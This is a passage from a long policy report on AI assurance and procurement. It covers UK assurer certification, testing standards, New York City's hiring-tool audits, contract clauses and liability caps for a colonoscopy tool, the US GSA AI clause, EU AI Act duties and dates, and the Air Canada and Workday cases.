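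DSIT considered certifying or registering individual assurers, certifying the methods they use, and accrediting their firms. It chose to start with individuals because it thought the market too immature for the other two. Many assurance services are made to order, and certifying a method might imply a consensus that doesn't exist. Certification could also be slow and expensive. DSIT cites a survey in which security certificates for computer products took six months to a year on average. It left certification of AI products out of its plan.

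In June 2026, the government launched a consortium led by BCS, the professional body for computing. In its first year, it is due to produce a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a map of the information that assurers need, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. BSI and UKAS are members. Their knowledge is useful, but BSI sells certificates, and BCS could later gain from running a professional register.

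techUK's *One year on* (2026) reports that the consortium was still working on all three tasks in September 2026. Britain had no agreed skills framework for assurers and no professional body to uphold standards, so a British hospital couldn't yet ask a tester for a recognised professional qualification in AI assurance.

The government also promised £11 million for new assurance methods, with a first round of applications in spring 2026. In September, techUK was still planning to discuss what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications". The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, is setting up a Centre for AI Measurement, which it calls a cornerstone of the fund. The contract notice *Centre for AI Measurement* (Find Tender, 2026) values NPL's contract at £10.5 million before tax. If the whole sum comes from the fund, little will be left for anyone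 else. The centre could still help buyers if its measurements let them compare two testers' results.

### Standards for the tests themselves

Two competent testers can reach different results on the same application if they choose different test cases or pass marks. In April 2026, Singapore proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmarks and red-teaming of generative AI. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) says the standard should make results easier to reproduce and compare. The proposal went to a meeting of the responsible ISO committee that month and was still at an early stage. International standards commonly take about three years from proposal to publication.

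The proposal builds on IMDA's Starter Kit, a voluntary guide that understates the number of prompts needed to find rare failures. IMDA can correct the error in the guide's next edition, but if it got into an international standard, testers in many countries might follow it for years.

Singapore's guides move faster than the international process. IMDA published its framework for AI agents in January 2026 and a starter kit for testing them in October. The kit has testers check whether an agent reached the right result, and also which tools it used, what information it read and whether it stayed within its permissions. According to Chee, IMDA consulted more than 20 deployers and testers, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These companies know how agents fail, but they also sell agents and would benefit from tests their products can pass.

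### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-studied case of a compulsory AI audit. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates must have an independent bias audit no more than a year old, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor calculates impact ratios, which compare the rates at which a tool selects people from different groups. If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 28 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 28/40, or 0.70. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 doesn't require a minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. The auditor doesn't have to check whether the tool picks people who can do the job.

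*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched for the required documents from 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the 373 employers without a published audit used no such tool, judged that theirs fell outside the law, or broke it. Employers with poor ratios have the strongest motive to decide that the law doesn't apply, so the published audits may give too favourable a picture of the tools in use.

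In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners about the law. They concluded that it had not clearly defined which tools it covers or who counts as an independent auditor. Auditors, vendors and employers settled these questions in practice, without job applicants. Groves's employer, the Ada Lovelace Institute, is now a member of the British consortium.

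*Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), an audit by the New York State Comptroller, found that the city department responsible for enforcement relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Complaints are a poor way to enforce this law because rejected applicants seldom know that software was involved, especially when the employer hasn't published the notice.

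These findings concern a weakly enforced law with a narrow test, so they don't show that audits fail in general. A hospital that refuses to buy without an audit report has more influence over a vendor than New York's job applicants had over employers. But the hospital has to read the report, because an audit can satisfy such a law even when it records a bad result.

### Who pays the tester

A tester who fails a client's product may lose the client. Singapore's sandbox doesn't remove this problem, because the tester may charge the deployer. Any public money for the fee goes to the deployer, so the deployer is still the customer.

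The best evidence on how to make auditors more independent comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that changed this for a randomly chosen group of factories. Their auditors were assigned at random and received a fixed fee from a central pool, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The researchers introduced the changes together, so the result doesn't show how much each one contributed. AI test results are also harder to recheck than chimney readings, because testers may not agree on what to measure.

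Accreditation partly discourages testing firms from passing bad products, since they could lose their status. This works only if someone compares a firm's reports with how the products later perform, which is difficult while results stay confidential. Small hospitals that pool their test cases could also split the fee and choose the tester themselves, so that the tester would depend on the buyers for its next job.

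### When the product outruns the certificate

A standard can also be out of date before it is published, because an international standard takes three years to develop and the model underlying an application may change several times in that period. DSIT similarly argues that firms would find certified assurance methods harder to update as good practice changes.

This objection is strongest against standards that list particular attack prompts or require a certain score on a particular benchmark. A rule that testers must draw a random sample, report its size and count severe errors separately would apply equally well to next year's model. Standards writers can set such rules now and leave the attack prompts and score thresholds to guides that change more often.

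A product certificate loses much of its value as soon as the vendor or model developer replaces the model. If a colonoscopy tool passes in January with a one-year certificate and its vendor switches models in March, the certificate remains valid for about ten months, even though nobody outside the company has tested the version now on sale. Quarterly retests would shorten that gap to at most three months, but at 200 patients a week, about 2,600 patients could still be examined with an untested version.

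A certifier could instead print the tested versions of the model and prompt on the certificate and end its validity when either changes. Vendors would object to paying for a full assessment after every small edit. It would be cheaper for them to rerun a fixed set of cases after each change, with a full assessment only if the results worsened or the tool took on a new use. The certifier would need to keep some cases secret, or the vendor could adjust the prompt until the tool passed them all.

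A new model affects an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate less, because the certificate covers the vendor's procedure for making changes. If a vendor has both certificates, the buyer can check how the vendor applied that procedure by asking when it last replaced the model, what tests followed and who approved the release.

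## Contract terms that carry safety duties

A certificate records what an outside assessor found on a particular date. If a buyer also wants the vendor to retest the product after replacing the model, or to pass on errors that other customers find, the buyer needs a contract that requires it.

### Turning a criterion into a duty

One illustrative criterion for a colonoscopy tool was that the drafted interval should be too long for at most 1 patient in 200. By itself this binds nobody. A contract has to name who is responsible, which patients and versions the limit covers, how the parties will count errors and what happens when there are too many. A clause might read:

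> The vendor warrants that no more than 1 in 200 patients within the intended use will have a drafted interval longer than the American guideline recommends. The hospital may test each new version on 950 randomly chosen patients. Two gastroenterologists will set the correct intervals for these patients without seeing the drafts. If a version fails, the vendor has 30 days to repair it before a retest on new cases. After a second failure, the hospital may end the contract and recover any fees paid in advance.

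The clause still doesn't specify how many errors count as a failure. If the tool makes at most one error in 950 patients, the parties can be 95% confident that it meets the limit. If it makes ten or more, they can be about as confident that it exceeds the limit. With two to nine errors, they can't be that confident either way, so the contract has to specify whether the tool passes or fails.

If the vendor must prove compliance, a tool with half the permitted error rate will fail about two times in three. If the hospital must prove a breach, it will be unable to do so about half the time when the tool has twice the permitted rate. A fair contract might require the vendor to prove compliance at the acceptance test, before any patient depends on the tool, and the hospital to prove a breach when it claims damages. If the results prove neither, the parties could agree to collect more cases.

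### Eleven clauses for one tool

The table applies the main types of clause to the same tool. The duties are illustrative.

| Clause | What it could require | How it can let the buyer down |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | The hospital may use the tool to draft follow-up intervals for the patients it has defined | The vendor's standard terms forbid use in medical decisions |
| Performance warranty | The error rate stays within the agreed limit | The vendor promises only that the product matches its own manual |
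| Acceptance test | The hospital pays in full once the tool passes on the hospital's cases | Silence for 30 days counts as acceptance |
| Access for testing and audit | The hospital can run its cases through the live version and read the vendor's test records | The vendor offers a separate demonstration version |
| Notice of model changes | The vendor gives 60 days' notice and keeps both versions available | The vendor merely updates a web page |
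| Incident notice | The vendor reports within 72 hours any error that could harm a patient, including errors at other hospitals | "Incident" means only a security breach |
| Data use | The vendor uses patients' reports only to run the service and deletes them afterwards | The ban on reuse omits data derived from the reports |
| Flow-down | The vendor's suppliers accept the same duties on data and notice | The model developer accepts only its own standard terms |
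| Exit | The hospital gets its logs and a list of affected patients, and the service runs for three more months | The exported logs omit the model version |
| Indemnity | The vendor pays if a patient sues the hospital over the tool's error | It covers only copyright claims |
| Liability cap | The vendor's maximum payment bears some relation to the likely loss | The cap also limits the indemnity |

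The permitted-use clause should match the context of use that the hospital wrote down before it looked for a product. If the vendor's terms exclude medical decisions, the hospital breaches them by using the tool for its intended purpose, and the vendor has a defence against the hospital's other claims. A vendor can have good reason to narrow the permitted use, and one that has tested its tool only on adults should be free to exclude children.

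Vendors often resist a performance warranty because accuracy depends partly on the buyer's scans and staff. The parties can limit the warranty to the tool's performance on legible, complete reports. The hospital would then have to find out how many of its reports qualify, since the warranty would not protect patients whose reports are excluded.

Some clauses are useful only together. Notice of a new model helps a hospital little unless the hospital can also test the model and reject it if the results are poor.

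### What a liability cap leaves the buyer

A liability cap limits the total one party can claim from the other. Suppose a hospital pays 100,000 a year for a tool, an error costs it 2 million, and the vendor is plainly at fault.

| Cap | Vendor pays | Hospital bears | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve months' fees | 100,000 | 1,900,000 | 5% |
| Three times the annual fee | 300,000 | 1,700,000 | 15% |

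Tripling the cap leaves the hospital bearing 85% of the loss. The hospital would need a cap of twenty years' fees to recover all of it.

Small differences in wording can reduce the payment further. If the cap equals the fees paid in the twelve months before the claim, and the hospital pays monthly, it would recover only about 33,000 for an error after four months. If the cap covers all claims over the life of the contract, the hospital may recover nothing for a second error. Many contracts also exclude "indirect" losses. If only 200,000 of the 2 million counted as direct, the hospital would recover 200,000 under the higher cap, and raising the cap again would not increase that amount.

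The vendor has a case for the cap too. If it earns 10,000 a year in profit on each such contract, one loss of 2 million would wipe out a year's profit from 200 customers. Many customers might also have losses at the same time, because a faulty model version reaches all of them at once. With 50 customers, the total could be 100 million, which a small company couldn't pay whatever its contracts promised. Buyers commonly ask for a higher cap, or no cap, on certain losses, such as those from a data breach, but the amount they can recover still depends on the vendor's assets and insurance.

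A vendor whose liability is capped also has a limited financial motive to prevent the rarest and largest losses. The clauses on testing, notice and suspension are therefore worth more to patients than they may seem to a lawyer negotiating over money, because they can stop a faulty tool before anyone has grounds for a claim.

### Promises the model developer hasn't made

A contract normally binds only the parties to it. A hospital has a contract with its vendor, and the vendor has a separate one with the model developer. If the vendor promises the hospital 90 days' notice of a model replacement, but the developer promises the vendor only 60, the vendor can't guarantee the full 90. A hospital that gets short notice can't recover the lost time, though it may be able to claim damages up to the liability cap in its contract.

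Forwarding the notice also takes time. If the vendor takes a week to forward a 60-day notice, the hospital has 53 days left, and it needs three weeks of that time to collect 600 new cases. Google gave only 29 days' notice for Gemini 2.5 Pro. With the same one-week delay, the hospital would finish collecting its cases one day before the switch.

A vendor can narrow the gap by choosing a developer with longer notice periods, running a model whose weights it holds, or keeping a second model tested and ready. It can also promise only what it controls, such as forwarding a notice promptly, and give the hospital the right to end the contract without penalty if no replacement model passes testing. A vendor that promises more is insuring the hospital against the developer's decisions, and the hospital should ask how the vendor would pay for any losses.

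### The US government's clause

In 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for many US federal agencies, wrote a standard clause for buying AI (GSAR 552.239-7001). It published the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March. Companies objected strongly, and GSA issued a redraft on 17 June. It adopted the final text at the end of September as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use the clause at once and had to use it in new contracts from 19 October.

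*GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) states that a deviation lasts until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the regulations. The contracting officer decides whether to add the new terms to existing contracts. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) reports that GSA planned to include the AI clause in its main set of long-term supply contracts on 6 November.

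*GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) and *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) are law firms' accounts of the June changes. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes several provisions of the final text, and Law Zava goes through its paragraphs on testing and model changes. The table compares the three versions.

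| Term | March draft | June redraft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | AI that the contractor supplies or uses for the contract | Language models that process government data, except in common commercial products or where incidental | Purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| Access to a successor model before the old one goes | 30 days for major versions and 15 for minor ones, with reasonable efforts | The same | The same |
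| Notice of weaker guardrails or worse output | Within seven days of identifying the change | The same, with an exception for unplanned changes and security emergencies | Within seven days of identifying the change |
| Government tests with its own benchmarks | At any time, on the system as deployed; the contractor must supply the tools | At any time | On the system as deployed; the contractor makes best efforts to supply the tools |
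| Right to suspend use | Until the contractor fixes the problem | The same | At any time |
| Suppliers | The contractor answers for every company that directly or indirectly provides the AI | Separate duties for four kinds of supplier | Duties pass to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Decommissioning costs after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, with no cap | A cap set by the contracting officer | At most 25% of the affected order |

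The March draft gave the government an irrevocable licence, for the length of the contract, to use the AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". It also barred the system from refusing a request because of the contractor's or its supplier's "discretionary policies". The June redraft removed both terms and limited the licence to the purposes and work defined in the contract, and to features the product already offered commercially. Will's account of the September changes does not mention a return to the March wording.

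The June redraft left out language models built into everyday products such as word processors, but the final clause expressly includes document and productivity tools, through which an organisation is most likely to acquire AI without a separate purchase. The clause exempts tools that a contractor uses only internally, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise.

### What the GSA clause gives a buyer

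The successor-access term covers testing a replacement model while the old one still runs. The March draft had already set the same 30- and 15-day periods as the June version and required only reasonable effort, though the law firm PilieroMazza described the June version as far less burdensome than its predecessor.

With that qualifier, the contractor promises reasonable efforts rather than a result. It is in breach only if it didn't try hard enough, which is harder to prove than a missing result. Law Zava therefore warns private buyers who want to copy the term not to treat it as a guarantee of access.

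The final text goes further in excusing contractors that don't control the model. When another company retires the model, the contractor must tell the government within five business days of receiving that company's notice, and must make best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it becomes available. These terms reflect what most vendors can do, but an agency whose vendor rents its model may not get the 30 days, and it is probably the agency that needs them most.

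Even if a hospital got fifteen days, it would not have enough time to test the new version on new patients. At 200 patients a week, it would see about 430. If the new version made no errors on them, the hospital could be 95% confident only that the version fails in fewer than about 1 in 140 cases, which isn't enough to show that it meets a limit of 1 in 200. A buyer can avoid the wait by keeping enough old cases with known answers to test the new version on the first day.

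The seven-day notice period starts when the contractor identifies a change that has materially weakened guardrails, increased bias or made answers worse, so the buyer is told only after the change has happened. A contractor that does little testing may never identify such a change, so the term works best for buyers who also use their right to test. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any negative effects found.

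The most useful part for other buyers is probably the right to test the system as deployed, with the vendor's prompt, retrieval and filters in place. The government may assess bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factor it chooses. The March draft did not require it to disclose its tests. According to Pullin and colleagues, the June version required disclosure only when the government acted against the contractor based on a finding of bias. Keeping tests secret stops a vendor from tuning the product to pass them, but makes a mistaken result harder to challenge.

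For agents, the final clause requires a record of intermediate actions, the models that handled each request, the sources retrieved and any access by human reviewers, to the extent the system logs them. The clause describes this record as "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". When a contract ends, the contractor must delete government data and custom developments, including fine-tuned weights, embeddings (numerical representations of text that search tools use), indexes and caches. A record showing only that the contractor deleted the uploaded files would not be enough.

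The clause was written mainly to protect government data, and it sets no maximum error rate. The March draft required incidents to be reported within 72 hours, but it took its definition of an incident from information security law. A wrong interval recommended by a colonoscopy tool that was working normally would probably not count. The final clause adds a 72-hour notice for material violations of the clause itself, but a wrong interval isn't obviously a material violation either. A hospital that copied the clause would still have to add its own acceptance criteria and a definition of an incident that includes harmful errors.

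### Industry's objections

Lawyers who advise contractors warned that the drafts would make contractors responsible for companies they don't control. The law firm Baker Botts gave the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Under the March draft, the company would have been vouching for its AI provider's compliance with every provision. Pullin and colleagues pointed out that such a provider might have no contract with the government and might not even know it was supporting a federal project.

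Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, caused a particular difficulty because a vendor can download one without dealing with its developer, so there may be nobody to accept the flow-down terms. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, called these obligations unworkable and asked for a phased start and lighter duties where the burden would be disproportionate. Nvidia, which sells AI chips and publishes its own models, argued that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

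GSA largely accepted that argument. Under the final text, the duties apply only to subcontractors that handle government data, and the contractor must use best efforts to vet them. The contractor shows compliance through subcontract terms that pass the duties down, subcontractors' written assurances and records of its checks.

The principle makes sense for data protection, because a developer that never receives the data can't leak it. It fits safety less well, because a developer that never sees a patient's report may still have trained the model that miscounts the polyps. A vendor that downloads the weights can keep them unchanged, so it has less need for notice of changes from the developer, but it won't have information about failures that the developer chose not to publish.

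The other main dispute concerned "unbiased AI principles", which a 2025 presidential order requires agencies to apply when they buy language models. The March draft called for commercial efforts to follow them, and the June version required contractors to ensure that models followed them. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported objections from Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia to parts of the June text, including these principles and the possible exclusion of open-source AI. The final clause instead calls for reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity, though contractors may still have to document how they test against the principles.

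*'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that reactions to the final text were mostly relieved. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called it a significant improvement but thought an official could still use the accuracy term to put political pressure on a vendor. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but didn't know what the clause meant by "unsolicited ideological content". The same vagueness makes a performance warranty useless, because if the parties can't tell what would count as a failure, the stronger party will decide afterwards.

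### Who sets the permitted use

The March draft's licence followed a dispute over a permitted-use clause. The US Department of Defense wanted to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic wanted to keep exclusions for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, the department gave Anthropic an ultimatum. Anthropic refused, and the administration then ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* describes the draft's ban on refusals as clearly a response to this dispute.

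The department held that the law and its own rules already limit what it may do, and that a supplier shouldn't add more limits. Elected officials, not a company's managers, answer for military decisions. Commanders also need to know that a system won't become unavailable during an operation because the supplier has reinterpreted its policy.

Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons without human involvement, and that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI can do with legally collected data. Vendors in many industries exclude uses for which their products are unsuitable. This practice supports Anthropic's position more strongly on autonomous weapons than on surveillance, where its objection was not mainly about reliability. A buyer who dislikes the terms can usually choose another supplier, though this is harder when few suppliers have comparable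 products.

Much of the disagreement is about whether "lawful" is a sufficient limit and who decides when a use crosses it. A term allowing "any lawful purpose" lets the buyer judge legality first, with courts reviewing that judgment later if a case reaches them. A term excluding specific uses gives the vendor a say beforehand. Contracts can also divide the authority to decide, for example by letting the buyer decide in an emergency and sending disputes to a joint panel afterwards.

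The March draft prohibited refusals based on discretionary policies, but said that this did not require a contractor to retrain the model or alter its weights. A vendor could have removed its filters and changed its prompt, but any refusals the model had learned in training would have remained.

The conflict eased on the civilian side. Capture Corner, a newsletter for government contractors, reported that GSA restored Anthropic to its civilian supply contracts on 3 April, three days after a federal judge's preliminary injunction took effect. A preliminary injunction applies while a case continues and doesn't finally decide it. *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (Will, 2026) reported that in September Anthropic extended its offer of Claude to civilian agencies at $1 per user until 31 October 2026. The deal did not resolve the dispute over military use.

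A hospital is unlikely to have a dispute of this kind, but it faces a smaller version of the problem if its contract refers to a usage policy that the vendor can rewrite at any time. The hospital could ask for the policy in force at signing to apply until renewal, except for changes the law requires.

### Model clauses in Europe and Australia

The European Commission's expert community on buying AI published updated model clauses for public buyers in March 2025, with one set for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk and a lighter set for the rest. Both put most of the duties on the supplier. Under the high-risk set, the supplier must run a risk management process, control the quality of its data, keep technical documentation and logs, make human oversight possible, and meet agreed levels of accuracy, robustness and security. The buyer may audit compliance.

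The EU clauses have the parties write the accuracy levels in an annex, which is an obvious place for an acceptance criterion. The GSA clause has no equivalent. If the annex were empty or vague, the supplier would have a duty to meet levels that nobody has set. The EU clauses also leave payment, acceptance, intellectual property and liability to the main contract, so a buyer could adopt the full set and still find the supplier's liability capped at twelve months' fees.

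The GSA clause relies less on the supplier's processes and more on the buyer's own tests and its power to stop using the product. This suits an agency with testers and a set of test cases. A small town with neither would benefit more from documents the supplier has to prepare, if someone there can understand them.

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes model clauses for suppliers that use AI while providing a service to the government and for suppliers that develop an AI system for it. The clauses for the first group are mainly meant to ensure that the buying agency knows about the AI and keeps control over its use. Those for the second group cover in more detail how the supplier builds, tests and oversees the system. A hospital that buys a finished product fits neither case exactly. As in Europe, the clauses go into a larger contract, which sets the liability cap.

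None of these texts can bind a model developer that hasn't agreed to them. The developer takes on their duties only if the vendor can get it to accept matching terms.

### What vendors actually sign

Parties usually keep negotiated AI contracts confidential, so there is little public evidence about them. Researchers can read standard terms, which show what a customer gets without negotiating. *Private Ordering and Generative AI* (Edwards, Szpotakowski and colleagues, 2024) examined the terms of a range of generative AI providers in early 2023 and concluded that providers presented themselves as neutral platforms, even though their products generate the content. The study concentrated on copyright and data protection, and providers have since rewritten many of their terms.

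Older studies of cloud computing contracts have more clearly defined samples and cover more of the questions relevant here. *Contracts for Clouds* (Bradshaw, Millard and Walden, 2011) analysed 31 sets of standard terms from 27 providers. Providers commonly disclaimed promises about the service's performance and limited their liability when it failed. *Negotiating Cloud Contracts* (Hon, Millard and Walden, 2012) drew on interviews with more than 20 providers, customers, law firms and others, and found that large customers, such as banks and governments, could sometimes obtain better terms, while small ones generally had to accept the terms offered.

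These studies predate today's AI products, so they can't show how often an AI vendor now accepts a performance warranty. But AI vendors are in a similar commercial position, since they offer many customers standard terms for a service they keep changing.

A small hospital that can change only a few terms should probably focus on the right to run its own test cases through the live product, prompt forwarding of the model developer's notices, and permission to leave without penalty if a new version fails. It has a better chance of getting these than a higher liability cap. They place little burden on an honest vendor, and the hospital can use them before a patient goes home with the wrong date. Raising the cap from one year's fees to three would still leave the hospital with most of a large loss.

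## Legal duties, liability and insurance

A hospital and an AI vendor can agree by contract which of them pays if the system gives a patient the wrong follow-up date. A liability cap in that contract doesn't limit what the patient can claim in court, because the patient didn't sign it. The hospital and vendor also can't agree to skip tests that a regulator requires.

### One model, two purposes

Under the European Union's AI Act, most duties for AI products depend on what the product is for. The Act defines a provider as an organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A vendor is usually a provider, while a hospital that builds and uses its own tool is both provider and deployer.

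Suppose two companies rent the same language model, one to build a tool that ranks job applicants and the other to build an assistant that suggests recipes. Only the hiring tool is high-risk under the EU AI Act, which lists filtering applications and evaluating candidates among its high-risk uses. A product with a listed use can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only converts CVs to a standard layout. This exemption doesn't apply to products that profile people.

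The recipe assistant isn't on the list. Its provider mainly has to tell users they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, and mark the text so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. The assistant can still hurt someone, so these light duties don't replace a hazard analysis. In 2023, a meal planner from the New Zealand supermarket chain Pak'nSave produced a recipe for a drink that would have given off chlorine gas, after a user entered cleaning products as ingredients.

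US federal agencies follow different rules. In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety, which can include access to a job. The table compares the main duties for a hiring tool.

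| Stage | Provider (EU) | Employer using the tool (EU) | US agency (M-25-21) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before use | Manage risks, check the training data, test accuracy, write technical documents, assess the tool against the Act and register it | Follow the provider's instructions | Test the tool for its real use and write an impact assessment |
| Human oversight | Design the tool so that people can oversee it | Appoint trained people with authority to intervene | Train the operators and make sure someone can intervene |
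| Records | Make the tool log events automatically | Keep the logs for at least six months | Document that it follows the minimum practices |
| During use | Monitor the tool, correct faults and report serious incidents | Monitor the tool, check the input data it controls, and suspend use if the tool presents a risk | Monitor performance and harmful effects |
| People affected | Tell employers how to interpret the output | Tell applicants about the tool and explain its role in a decision on request | Offer a way to appeal, and consult users and the public |

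The provider of a hiring tool carries out its own conformity assessment, without an outside certifier. The Act doesn't expressly require a private employer to test the tool's accuracy itself before using it, whereas M-25-21 requires US federal agencies to test before deployment. This is a gap in the European rules, because a tool can perform much worse in use than its vendor reported, as Epic's sepsis model did in Michigan.

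Penalties are stronger in Europe, where a company that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or, for smaller firms, whichever is lower. The US memorandum M-25-21 governs how federal agencies manage themselves. Agencies had to follow its minimum practices by April 2026 or stop using the application, but an agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice by giving written reasons. A rejected applicant can't sue on the memorandum alone.

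### When a deployer becomes a provider

Under Article 25 of the Act, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Suppose a supermarket buys a general chat assistant to answer questions about recipes, and its personnel department starts using it to rank applicants. The supermarket becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though nobody has changed the code, and would have to write technical documentation for a system it didn't build.

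The original provider must give the new provider the information and technical access it reasonably needs, unless the original provider has clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk one. Many vendors' standard terms forbid such uses. A customer that ignores the ban may therefore take on all the provider's duties without any right to the documents it needs to fulfil them.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm's copy of the amended Act, shows that a product's intended purpose depends on sales materials and statements as well as the manual. A vendor therefore can't always avoid responsibility for a use by banning it in the manual. If a salesperson tells employers that an AI assistant is good at ranking applicants, that statement helps determine the product's intended purpose.

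Replacing the model can count as a substantial modification. A change qualifies if the provider's original assessment didn't plan for it and it either affects compliance with the Act's high-risk requirements or changes the system's purpose. A vendor that expects to replace its model every year has good reason to describe in that assessment how it will test each replacement.

### The dates now in force

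The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. The law firm Steptoe notes that it did not change duties already in force.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices and a duty concerning staff's knowledge of AI |
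| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including telling users that they are dealing with an AI |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated content by products already on sale before August 2026, and new bans on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring |
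| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The duties for the recipe assistant therefore already apply, but the main ones for the hiring tool don't yet. Employers still have to obey discrimination and data protection law. A colonoscopy tool sold in Europe would probably fall under the 2028 date, because European medical-device law usually requires an outside assessment of software that informs treatment.

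European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that one of the standards providers were waiting for, on quality management, came out that month and that the others are still in development. A provider that follows an officially listed standard can presume that it meets the matching legal requirement, but without such a standard it has to show that it complies itself.

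Products for private customers that are on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly. This gives vendors a reason to launch early and then avoid large changes. Vendors that rent their models may not be able to avoid such changes for long, because they may have to replace a model within months. The amending regulation doesn't specify whether a new model counts as a significant design change, and the answer probably depends on how much the product's behaviour changes.

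### Air Canada and its chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot said that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. It linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused Moffatt a refund.

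The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia, which hears small claims, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in 2024. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal understood this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

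The decision against Air Canada was final on the facts, and deployers elsewhere would be unwise to expect a more lenient result. But it came from a small-claims tribunal whose decisions don't bind other courts, and no vendor was a party. The tribunal also rejected the argument that a correct page elsewhere on the site excused the chatbot's error, because a customer couldn't know whether to trust the page or the chatbot. A general warning to check the chatbot's answers might have strengthened Air Canada's case somewhat, but the tribunal didn't have to decide that.

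### Workday and the liability of vendors

*Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether the vendor can be liable too. Workday sells software that employers use to receive and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and got none. One rejection arrived less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. He sued Workday in February 2023.

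Workday argued that it only supplied software. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin responded with the hypothetical case of a vendor that secretly builds a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers that use the tool don't know this, so they don't intend to discriminate. If the law didn't cover the vendor, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

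Lin ruled that a company can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer delegates a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants, whether a person or software carries out that function. At that stage, a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Lin didn't find that Workday had rejected anyone.

| Question | What the court has done | What remains open |
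|---|---|---|
| Is Workday an employment agency? | Dismissed this theory in July 2024 | Nothing before this judge |
| Did Workday discriminate on purpose? | Dismissed these claims in July 2024 | Nothing before this judge |
| Can a software vendor be liable as an employer's agent? | Ruled in July 2024 that it can | Whether employers really delegated hiring decisions to Workday |
| Does federal age law cover applicants harmed by a neutral practice? | Ruled in 2026 that it does | A possible appeal after the case ends |
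| Can the applicants use California law? | Let the claims proceed in June 2026 | Whether Workday broke that law |
| Can older applicants sue as a group? | Gave preliminary approval in May 2025 | Workday's request to break up the group |
| Did the software discriminate? | Made no finding | The whole question |

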